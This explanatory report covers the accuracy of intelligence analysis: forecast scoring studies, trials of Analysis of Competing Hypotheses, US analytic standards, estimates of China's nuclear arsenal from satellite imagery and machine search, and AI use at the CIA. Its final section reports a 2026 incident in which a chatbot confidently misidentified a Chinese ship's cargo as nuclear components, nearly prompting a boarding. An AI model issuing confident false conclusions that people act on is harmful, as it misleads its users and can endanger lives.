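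A more honest estimate might not have prevented the war. Jervis thinks that Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, acted mainly because they believed Saddam would never change. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises his broader argument that presidents want clear answers, partly to win public support and partly to sleep at night. In the October estimate, the agencies plainly admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, when they had got it badly wrong. The admission came on page 13, after the estimate had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

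## Experiments on methods of intelligence analysis

Famous cases, such as the misjudgments of Soviet missiles and Iraqi laboratories, are too few to show how often analysts are right or which of their methods help. Psychologists have therefore scored thousands of intelligence forecasts against what later happened. They have also run trials in which some analysts use a recommended method and others work as they please. The analysts they scored did well on short-range questions, but the best-known method for weighing evidence did not make analysts more accurate.

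### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. If an analyst gives each of ten events an 80 percent chance and eight of them happen, those eight score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the other two score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Calling all ten certain would have averaged 0.20, as would giving each a 60 percent chance. The score therefore favours calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

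Measures cruder than the Brier score can reward analysts for overstating their confidence. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) imagine an analyst who thinks Syria's president has a 60 percent chance of staying in power until the end of the year. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, she averages 0.52 by reporting 60 percent and 0.60 by claiming certainty that he will stay. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she averages 0.24 by reporting 60 percent and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

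*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside their division judged the outcomes. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of the forecasts. Their average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.074. Using the overall frequency of the events as the forecast every time would have scored 0.24.

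The analysts were also underconfident, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to professional caution. The American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 was overconfident, so intelligence analysts are not consistently biased in either direction.

A steady bias is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that pushes every probability f away from 50 percent:

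f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

The correction that Mandel and Barnes tested turns a forecast of 75 percent into about 92 percent. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. But they chose the correction's exponent, 2.2, to fit the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so new forecasts would probably improve less. They also tried a version limited to the numbers on the analysts' own scale, and it turned 90 percent into 100. An office that did this to its estimates of secret weapons would report certainty where its analysts had doubts. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

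The score left out forecasts with vague words such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. Adding the vague forecasts as 50 percent guesses raised the Brier score only to 0.097. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and translated verbal probabilities into numbers for the 2,013 that could be scored. The analysts were again well calibrated but underconfident. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) says that most intelligence agencies do not track their accuracy and so do not know their biases.

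### Forecasting tournaments

The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best of the political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had studied earlier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the two groups had answered different kinds of question. Tetlock's experts did worst on forecasts that often covered five years or more, whereas 59 percent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96 percent less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated the questions for difficulty only after the events, when even a surprising outcome can seem to have been obvious.

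A tournament removes much of this problem by giving everyone the same questions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament on world politics, and a group led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers and colleagues, covers two years of the tournament, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The same people tended to do well throughout, so luck cannot explain most of their success. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and were more open-minded. People also tended to be more accurate if they were trained in probability or worked in a team whose members shared information and discussed their reasons.

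An agency can adopt the training and teamwork more easily than it can change its analysts' abilities. The tournament also tested both in randomised experiments, so those results are stronger evidence than a comparison of good and bad forecasters would be. Over similar periods, the best teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts.

It is less clear whether the tournament forecasters beat American intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers cite a second-hand report by a *Washington Post* columnist that the forecasters did. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which people bet on events. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, not numbers, readers had to guess what probability each passage implied. Their guesses closely followed their own opinions about the events,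 so the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy as much as the reports'.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for a favoured explanation and discount the rest. Analysts list every explanation they can think of and all the relevant evidence, then rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). They drop evidence that fits all the explanations equally well. They then add up only the negative ratings for each explanation and rank the one whose total is closest to zero as the most likely.

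The table shows an invented case of a guarded site in a rival country, using ratings from an example in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018).

| Evidence | Missile depot | Ordinary supply depot |
|---|---|---|
| Three rings of fencing | +2 | 0 |
| A crane that can lift 30 tons | +2 | 0 |
| Roads with wide turns | +2 | +1 |
| Officers from a missile regiment | +2 | 0 |
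| No power line to the site | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

ACH ranks the supply depot as more likely, although four of the five items point towards missiles. Heuer's rule is based on the idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. A single black swan does refute the claim that all swans are white. But a missing power line does not rule out a missile depot, which might have its own generator. ACH also has no step for base rates, such as the share of similar guarded sites that hold missiles.

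Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on fifty British intelligence analysts, who had about fourteen months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to learn and use the method, while the other half worked as they liked and had the training afterwards. All of the analysts judged which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common twelve characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language. If the characteristics are independent, applying Bayes' rule to these figures gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

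The ACH group's answers were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21. The difference could be chance, since the margin of error ran from 2 points in the method's favour to 11 points against it. The trial therefore does not prove that ACH does harm, but it suggests that any benefit on this task is small. Both groups did badly. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the sum averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. Someone who ignored the evidence about the man and just repeated the tribes' population shares would have been off by only 9.5 points.

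Simple arithmetic improved the estimates more than the method did. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four figures to add up to 100 percent, then averaged the results across all fifty analysts. The error fell from 23 points to 9, a reduction of 61 percent, but the averaged estimates were only as accurate as the population shares. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme figures towards the middle. Averaging more analysts steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, which did not happen with random answers and is therefore better evidence of real knowledge. Most of the reduction in error came from combining just two or three people.

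Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work and found mixed results on confirmation bias. Twenty of the 25 analysts in the ACH group considered how well each item distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the 25 untrained analysts. But the untrained analysts were just as likely to consider all four tribes, and most of them already counted evidence both for and against. When listing future signs to watch for, the ACH group was about as likely to name ones that would confirm its conclusion as ones that would contradict it.

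ACH made the analysts less consistent. Only one of the 25 analysts trained in ACH applied the rating scale in the same way throughout, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. None of the 16 untrained analysts whose work could be checked did this. Three of the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. About a third of each group picked the right tribe.

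Defenders of ACH can fairly object that this was a tidy puzzle for junior analysts, and that only five of those trained followed the rule of counting negative ratings alone. ACH's table may be more useful when analysts have to keep track of hundreds of reports. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should work on a messy one, but they had not tested that. In an earlier trial they review, with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, later tested ACH with sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Overall, the experiments so far show little or no benefit.

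### What the rules require

After the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 that made the agencies evaluate their analytic tradecraft, the methods and standards by which analysts weigh evidence and state conclusions. According to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, a 2007 order called Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned this requirement into rules for every report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, say when a judgment has changed, and use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias".

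The directive gives verbal probabilities fixed meanings, much as Kent had proposed decades earlier. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Analysts may not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because confidence describes how good the evidence is. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of them used this scale. The analyst suggests replacing its seven steps with four. More analysts might use the simpler scale, but its wider ranges would tell readers less.

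Agencies must review their reports against these standards every year and train their analysts in them. One standard is that judgments be accurate, but the directive does not require anyone to record forecasts and score them against events. A report with well-described sources and careful wording can therefore pass review and still be wrong. The reviews also need staff, and *Estimating the estimators* reports that in July 2026 the acting director announced a cut of about 30 percent in the office that runs them, though the *New York Times* questioned how much of the cut had taken place.

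In 2018 Welton Chang, Tetlock and two colleagues criticised the agencies for adopting structured techniques such as ACH without testing them. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) develops two of the objections. First, agencies treat each bias as something to reduce, although it usually has an opposite. Warning analysts about overconfidence may just make them underconfident, as the Canadian analysts already were. Second, agencies overlook noise, the random differences between analysts who see the same evidence. ACH adds to the noise because it does not define "consistent". One analyst may judge how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true, while another judges how likely the explanation is given the evidence.

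When colleagues suggested a trial of ACH in 2010, Heuer replied that it was common sense that starting from several hypotheses would lead to better analysis, and questioned whether "we really need an empirical analysis". The British trial suggests that empirical testing was needed.

Friedman and Zeckhauser have a different complaint about ACH. It ranks explanations by likelihood, so an unlikely but disastrous one ends up at the bottom. They want analysts to list the main possibilities and state the probability and consequences of each separately, much as the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had suggested after the Soviet war scare. Of the 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates they examined from 1964 to 1994, 53 percent discussed a single possibility and only 4 percent gave any numerical probability. Just one, on the crisis in the Soviet Union in 1990, gave numbers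 for more than two outcomes.

Vague wording does the most damage when the probability is small. Cold War estimates repeatedly called a Soviet attack unlikely, but a 1 percent chance each year would have warranted very different policies from a 0.01 percent chance. The directive's lowest category, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent, so it cannot express that difference either.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also want agencies to give more weight to surprising reports. US Army guidance tells officers to mark down a report that contradicts other information, although such a report could change an estimate the most. In 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a warning of an attack on Pearl Harbor, which the Navy traced to the Peruvian ambassador's chef and discarded. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that a chef's story was no basis for an alert, but think the Navy should have kept it in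 case similar reports arrived. Giving surprising reports more weight also risks letting through more fabricators like Curveball, whose stories about Iraqi laboratories would have been very important if true. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose grading a report's reliability and novelty separately, but this would help only if readers looked at both grades.

Their survey shows that the estimates rarely stated probabilities, but it cannot show that ministers would have made better decisions if the estimates had done so. The practices that have measurably improved accuracy are training in probability, sharing reasoning within teams, averaging several people's estimates and correcting a known bias. The directive requires none of these by name. It does require source descriptions and alternatives, which may still be useful because they let a reader see how weak the evidence is. Its probability scale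 would at least make it possible to score estimates if analysts used it.

Some practitioners expect AI to make the required methods more useful. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that software can now test competing hypotheses at scale, which used to take analysts a great deal of time. But faster testing does not fix a faulty scoring rule, and analysts must still judge whether the software is right. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, published in September 2026, tested how people who were not intelligence analysts made decisions with AI advice. With correct advice, they were right 53 percent of the time and 63 percent confident on average. When the advice was wrong but sounded confident, their accuracy fell to 40 percent while their confidence stayed at 63 percent. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the confident tone may not have caused the gap. Still, the pattern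 is what one would expect from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### When the answer stays hidden

Most of these studies scored answers to questions that were soon resolved, but estimates of hidden capabilities often extend years ahead. American forecasts of Soviet missiles were usually good for the next two years and much worse beyond that. Rivals also try to mislead analysts, whereas the analysts in the British trial knew that the captured man had taken a truth serum.

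A concealed programme may never be exposed, so an office's record can be a misleading measure of its accuracy. Suppose an office gives each of 100 suspected programmes a 20 percent chance of being real. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, so 20 are real, but only five are ever exposed, and nobody can prove that any of the other 95 doesn't exist. If the office counts all 95 as imaginary, it will seem to have overestimated the danger fourfold. If it counts only the five settled cases, it will seem to have underestimated the danger, because all five were real and it gave each only a 20 percent chance. Adjusting future estimates to fit either result would make them less accurate.

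There are also too few cases to tell whether an analyst's confidence is justified. An analyst who says "90 percent" but is right only 75 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of getting at least nine out of ten judgments right, but less than a one in a thousand chance of getting at least ninety out of a hundred right. The Canadian analysts averaged about a hundred scored forecasts each, but few analysts will ever make a hundred judgments about secret weapons programmes and learn the answers.

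Even a known outcome may not settle who was right. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of forecasting whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by a certain date. If they do not, a forecaster who gave a high probability scores badly, even if one nervous junior officer could have started a clash. The Brier score also gives a missed war the same penalty as an equally confident false alarm, although governments consider a missed war worse.

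An intelligence office can get some feedback by breaking a question about something hidden into smaller questions that can be answered sooner. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a new building is a missile factory. The analyst also thinks satellites have a 60 percent chance of seeing a rail line to the building by December if it is a factory, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. The forecast for the rail line is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 percent, which the office can score in December. If the line appears, the probability of a factory rises to 93 percent, and if it does not, the probability falls to 51 percent. A hundred such forecasts would show whether the analyst is good at predicting rail lines. They would be weaker evidence that the analyst is good at identifying factories, especially if the rival knows what the satellites are looking for.

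## Counting China's nuclear weapons with satellite images and machine search

China has never said how many nuclear weapons it has, so outsiders estimate the number from photographs, official remarks and guesses about how much plutonium it has made. In 2011 a university study suggested that it might have 3,000 warheads, when the true number was probably nearer 240. In 2020 the US Department of Defense greatly underestimated how fast the arsenal would grow. Satellite pictures have improved greatly since the Corona film of 1960, and software can now search them for missile sites, but neither can show what is inside a closed silo.

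### Tunnels and the figure of 3,000

Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, had his students study the tunnels where China hides missiles. According to Voice of America, twenty students translated 1.5 million Chinese characters over three years from sources including military manuals and blogs. Karber said China could have more than 4,800 kilometres of tunnels, which might hide between 2,000 and 4,000 nuclear weapons. Many headlines used the figure of 3,000.

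In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011), Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium, or 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 25 kilograms of uranium each. Outside experts thought China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. Because each warhead needed both, the plutonium would have limited China to 450 to 600 warheads, even though the uranium was enough for 640 to 1,060.

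The real number was probably lower still, because nuclear states keep some material in reserve and a warhead needs a missile or an aircraft to carry it. The Georgetown study included all of China's missiles in its projection, although most of them were conventional or could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Kristensen's own estimate was about 240 warheads.

Kristensen also found a mistake in the study's reading of its satellite images. The study identified a valley near Kunming as a base for the DF-31, a long-range missile carried on a large truck, apparently based on a post on a Chinese web forum. Kristensen laid an image of the truck over the site and found the roads and tunnel entrances too narrow for it. He thought the buildings were probably a munitions depot.

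No one disputed that the tunnels existed. Space War's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* notes that the Pentagon had told Congress the same year that China might have 5,000 kilometres of them. The mistake was to infer the size of the arsenal from the length of the tunnels. Zhang argues in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that China built them to protect a few hundred weapons from a first strike. A country with few missiles has none to spare, so it has at least as much reason to dig tunnels as a country with thousands. Long tunnels were therefore weak evidence of a large arsenal, much as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was weak evidence of weapons.

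Kristensen's ceiling was firmer, but it was also an estimate. By 2023 the international panel whose figures he had used put China's weapons plutonium at about 2.9 tonnes. China had reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s, so most of the increase over earlier figures probably came from better estimates of old production. At 3 to 4 kilograms per warhead, 2.9 tonnes would be enough for about 725 to 970. That is still too little for 3,000 warheads of the kind he considered, but it leaves much more room for the arsenal to grow than the 2011 figures did.

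### A forecast that was too low

American agencies had overestimated China's arsenal before. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) recall in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated the number in the low 200s and forecast that it would at least double within ten years. In 2022 it said the stockpile had passed 400.

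| Pentagon report | Warheads | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | at least double in a decade |
| 2021 | none given here | 700 by 2027, up to 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | over 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | over 500 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | over 600 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s | over 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 forecast was technically correct because it said "at least", but anyone who planned for 400 warheads in 2030 was off by eight years. Part of the jump may have come from the Pentagon correcting its count. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts the stockpile at about 290 warheads in 2019, well above the Pentagon's figure of 220 for 2020. Growing from 290 in 2019 to 400 in 2022 means adding about 40 warheads a year, compared with 90 a year if the stockpile was 220 in 2020.

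In 2021 several groups of outside researchers found the clearest sign of China's nuclear build-up in commercial satellite pictures. Since March 2020, China had been digging three fields of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Before then it had only 18 silos for such missiles, all for an older, liquid-fuelled type, and it is now adding 30 more silos for that type.

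According to Zhang, Chinese leaders decided the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, mainly because they feared that American weapons and missile defences could leave them unable to strike back. If he is right, they made the decision about four years before the Pentagon's forecast, and satellite images could not have shown it. American forecasters faced the same problem with Soviet missiles in 1963.

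Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon made its later forecasts by extending the yearly growth between 2019 and 2023 in a straight line to 2030, and that extending the line to 2035 gives the figure of 1,500. Such forecasts will be wrong if the rate changes, and it may have changed already. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes a slower rate of production in 2024. It still forecasts more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require adding about 65 a year. Since 2022 the reports have left out the forecast for 2035 without explanation.

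General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that China had outpaced every US estimate. China did outpace the 2020 forecast, but not those from 1984 and 1999. In February 2026 a senior State Department official said that China might reach parity within four or five years. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, so to match that total China would have to add some 600 a year, about six times its fastest recent rate. The claim is easier to defend if parity refers to a narrower measure, such as the number of weapons ready to fire.

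### What is in the silos

A silo field is easy to count. The 120 silos at Yumen stand about three kilometres apart in an almost perfect triangular grid, so they are hard to mistake for wells or mines, as a single hole might be. Satellites can also photograph the site repeatedly during the years of construction.

Once the lid is closed, a full silo looks the same as an empty one in a satellite image. To photograph a missile being loaded, a satellite would have to pass over on a clear day while a crew was lowering the missile in, with nothing covering the work. Even then, the image would not show whether the missile had a warhead. China probably stores nearly all its warheads away from its launchers in peacetime, and it might bring them to the silos only in a crisis.

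The number of warheads per missile is also uncertain. A 2020 US Air Force report listed the DF-31A with one warhead, but General Cotton suggested in 2023 that it could carry several. The same photographs of 320 silos are therefore compatible with no warheads today, 100 if China has filled 100 silos with single-warhead missiles, 320 if it fills them all with such missiles, or 960 if it fills them all with missiles that carry three warheads each.

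In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. A year earlier it had said only that China had loaded some. Kristensen and colleagues searched pictures from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields, but they do not rule it out. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on agents or intercepted messages. Such sources may be excellent or as unreliable as Curveball, and outsiders cannot check them.

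Other analysts think the Pentagon's figure is too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, infers that about 150 silos are armed from the Pentagon's count of 550 intercontinental launchers and 400 missiles. But the difference between those numbers is how many launchers must be empty. If all the empty launchers were in the new fields, and the Pentagon had counted every silo there, 170 silos would be full. If some of the 400 missiles are spares for truck-mounted launchers, fewer silos would be full. Korda adds that the launcher totals may include unfinished launchers.

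Schneider also argues that warhead production cannot have slowed while China was arming more silos, and he suspects Chinese disinformation or biased analysts. A simpler explanation is that China made the warheads first and is still installing the missiles. He makes stronger points about China's expanding warhead factories and the Pentagon's failure to foresee how fast the stockpile would grow, but neither is evidence of deception.

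Agreement among outside estimates does little to settle the dispute, because the three matching figures are closer to one estimate, which itself relies on the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues put the stockpile at about 620 warheads. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports the same number from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Zhang gives it too. But Kristensen has long helped to compile SIPRI's figures, and Zhang cites SIPRI. Kristensen and colleagues say they can reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those, their count would be about 460. They also warn that reports on China build on one another in this way, sometimes without the reader knowing.

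In September 2026, after five years of silence, China showed part of what its silos hold, according to the Croatian newspaper report *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (Jutarnji list, 2026). But a government can show a full silo whenever it likes, and one full silo is little evidence of what the other 319 hold.

### How software searches the pictures

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri showed how a machine could help with the search. They looked for air-defence bases, which usually have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. The team trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, on pictures of known sites and of ordinary ground nearby. Then they cut images of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern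 China into 19.6 million overlapping squares and had the network score each one.

The network flagged about 9,300 squares. Because one base can set off several alerts, a second program grouped neighbouring squares and produced a ranked list of about 2,100 places. Four people with no experience of reading satellite images then checked the list. They took 42 minutes on average, compared with roughly 57 hours for a search by eye, and were about as accurate.

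The people were essential because the area had only 16 known sites and fewer than one candidate in a hundred was real. A follow-up paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), used a newer network that scored above 99 percent on test images. The network cut the list to 354 candidates and still found all 16 sites, but only 4.5 percent of the candidates were real.

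The low base rate explains the gap. The tests contained one missile site for every four pictures of something else, while the landscape contained 16 sites among millions of squares. Suppose software searches one million tiles, 100 of which contain a missile site. It detects 95 percent of the sites and raises a false alarm on just 0.1 percent of the other tiles. It will find 95 real sites and about 1,000 false ones:

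95 / (95 + 1,000) = 8.7 percent.

A second check can remove most of the false sites. If it has the same error rates as the first check, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will confirm 90 of the real sites and only one of the false ones. About 99 percent of the remaining sites will be real, but five more real sites will be missed.

Real checks do much worse than this because the second program tends to mistake the same places for missile sites as the first. Cannaday and colleagues used further networks to search each of the 354 places for parts of a base, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. One version kept all 16 real sites and 39 false ones, while a stricter version kept 15 real sites and 11 false ones. The table applies those results to the invented example.

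| Second check | Real sites kept | False alarms kept | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The first program again | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Parts of the base, keeping every site | 95 | about 115 | 45% |
| Parts of the base, stricter | 89 | about 33 | 73% |
| Fully independent, same error rates | 90 | 1 | 99% |

The results in the two middle rows are probably too favorable. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of networks and rules and reported the best, and with only 16 real sites, some combinations would have done well by luck. But the gain is large enough to help choose what a person should look at next.

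Newer systems combine ordinary pictures with heat sensors, which can reveal a working reactor or enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe early promise but say that detection without human help remains difficult because states disguise the signs. They also expect agencies to adopt better tools slowly, usually after a crisis, while commercial AI steadily makes secret work on weapons easier. They illustrate this with an index that starts detection at 50 points and concealment at 20. They chose those numbers to explore the problem, so the index cannot show whether detection or concealment is actually ahead. Image recognition has improved quickly since the research they cite, but a better program still can't recover what a picture does not contain.

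The organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests uses machine learning to separate explosions from earthquakes. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organisation confirmed two small tremors near China's test site that day, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. Norwegian seismologists could not rule out a natural earthquake.

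### New designs, camouflage and decoys

A program trained on known sites learns what those sites look like. Marcum and colleagues had 2,570 verified air-defence sites from around the world, but they left out 361 because their launch pads were spread too widely to fit in the square image the network could process. The finished system was likely to miss sites that large. It did help find two recently built sites in China, so it could recognise new examples of a familiar design.

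Cannaday and colleagues report that their system found 100 percent of the sites, meaning the 16 that were already known. The tests could not show how well it would find an unfamiliar type of site. If there had been a seventeenth site of an unknown type, missing it would not have counted as an error, and if the software had flagged it, a reviewer might have marked it as a false alarm.

The Soviet Union had copied its test pads, which helped American analysts in 1961, but China's silo fields differ even within one programme. Yumen and Hami each have a single perimeter and silos in a regular grid. At Yulin, each silo has its own perimeter and the positions are more random. A program trained to detect the grid might find the first two fields and miss Yulin, and its operators would then report 230 silos instead of 320.

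Camouflage leads to underestimates in the same way. Suppose the state in the earlier example completely hides half of its 100 sites, and the software finds about 47 of the other 50. An analyst who knows that the software detects 95 percent of sites in tests will correct the figure to 50 and feel confident in it, even though that rate is accurate only for sites that nobody has hidden.

Covers over silos can also have harmless explanations. In April and May 2024, China put camouflage structures over more than 30 silos at Yumen, which might have looked like crews loading missiles in secret. Kristensen and colleagues judged that the structures were too low for that. American intelligence had reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly, so the crews were probably repairing them. Kristensen and colleagues needed the height of the structures, the timing and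 a report from a different kind of source to reach this conclusion, whereas a program trained to flag covered silos would only have detected the covers.

Decoys raise the count, and they fool the second check as well as the first. Suppose the state builds 200 dummy sites that look exactly like its 100 real ones. Two image checks, each 95 percent sensitive, will pass about 90 real sites and 180 dummies, so only a third of the confirmed sites are real. Another check of the same kind would not change that proportion, because the dummies have every feature the software looks for. Analysts need evidence that a dummy would not produce, such as radio traffic, heat or regular fuel deliveries, and a careful rival may fake some of that too.

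An empty silo can serve as a decoy. An attacker who cannot tell which of the 320 silos hold missiles may have to aim at all of them, so even the empty ones give China some protection. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes new pads and a large network of other military sites around the silo fields. Software can count those too, but an analyst can learn very little from an empty pad. Marcum and colleagues had already found that they could not tell from a single picture whether an air-defence site was in use, because crews regularly move the missiles between sites or store them in nearby buildings.

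## Language models as intelligence analysts

Language models can read reports, suggest what they mean and draft the conclusion, whereas image-recognition software only finds objects for an analyst to judge. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. It plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

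Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a stronger account, in which no human helped write the report and every analytic platform will have an AI coworker within two years. This account is hard to reconcile with Ellis's assurance that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Neither outlet reported what the document was about or whether it was accurate, so the disclosure shows how far the CIA has adopted AI but not how well the AI works.

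The CIA wants to adopt AI quickly. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Desmarais (2026) cites media reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. China is also interested in using generative AI for intelligence work, according to military articles, patent applications and procurement records studied by the security company Recorded Future (2025), though such documents reveal more about plans than about results.

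Contractors have claimed successes. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty. That was a good forecast, but judging the firm's method would require seeing its other forecasts, because a program that gave every feared war an 80 percent chance would also have predicted this one.

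### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed Americans prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, quoting a source who called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

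Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

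The story depends on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command had not replied when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

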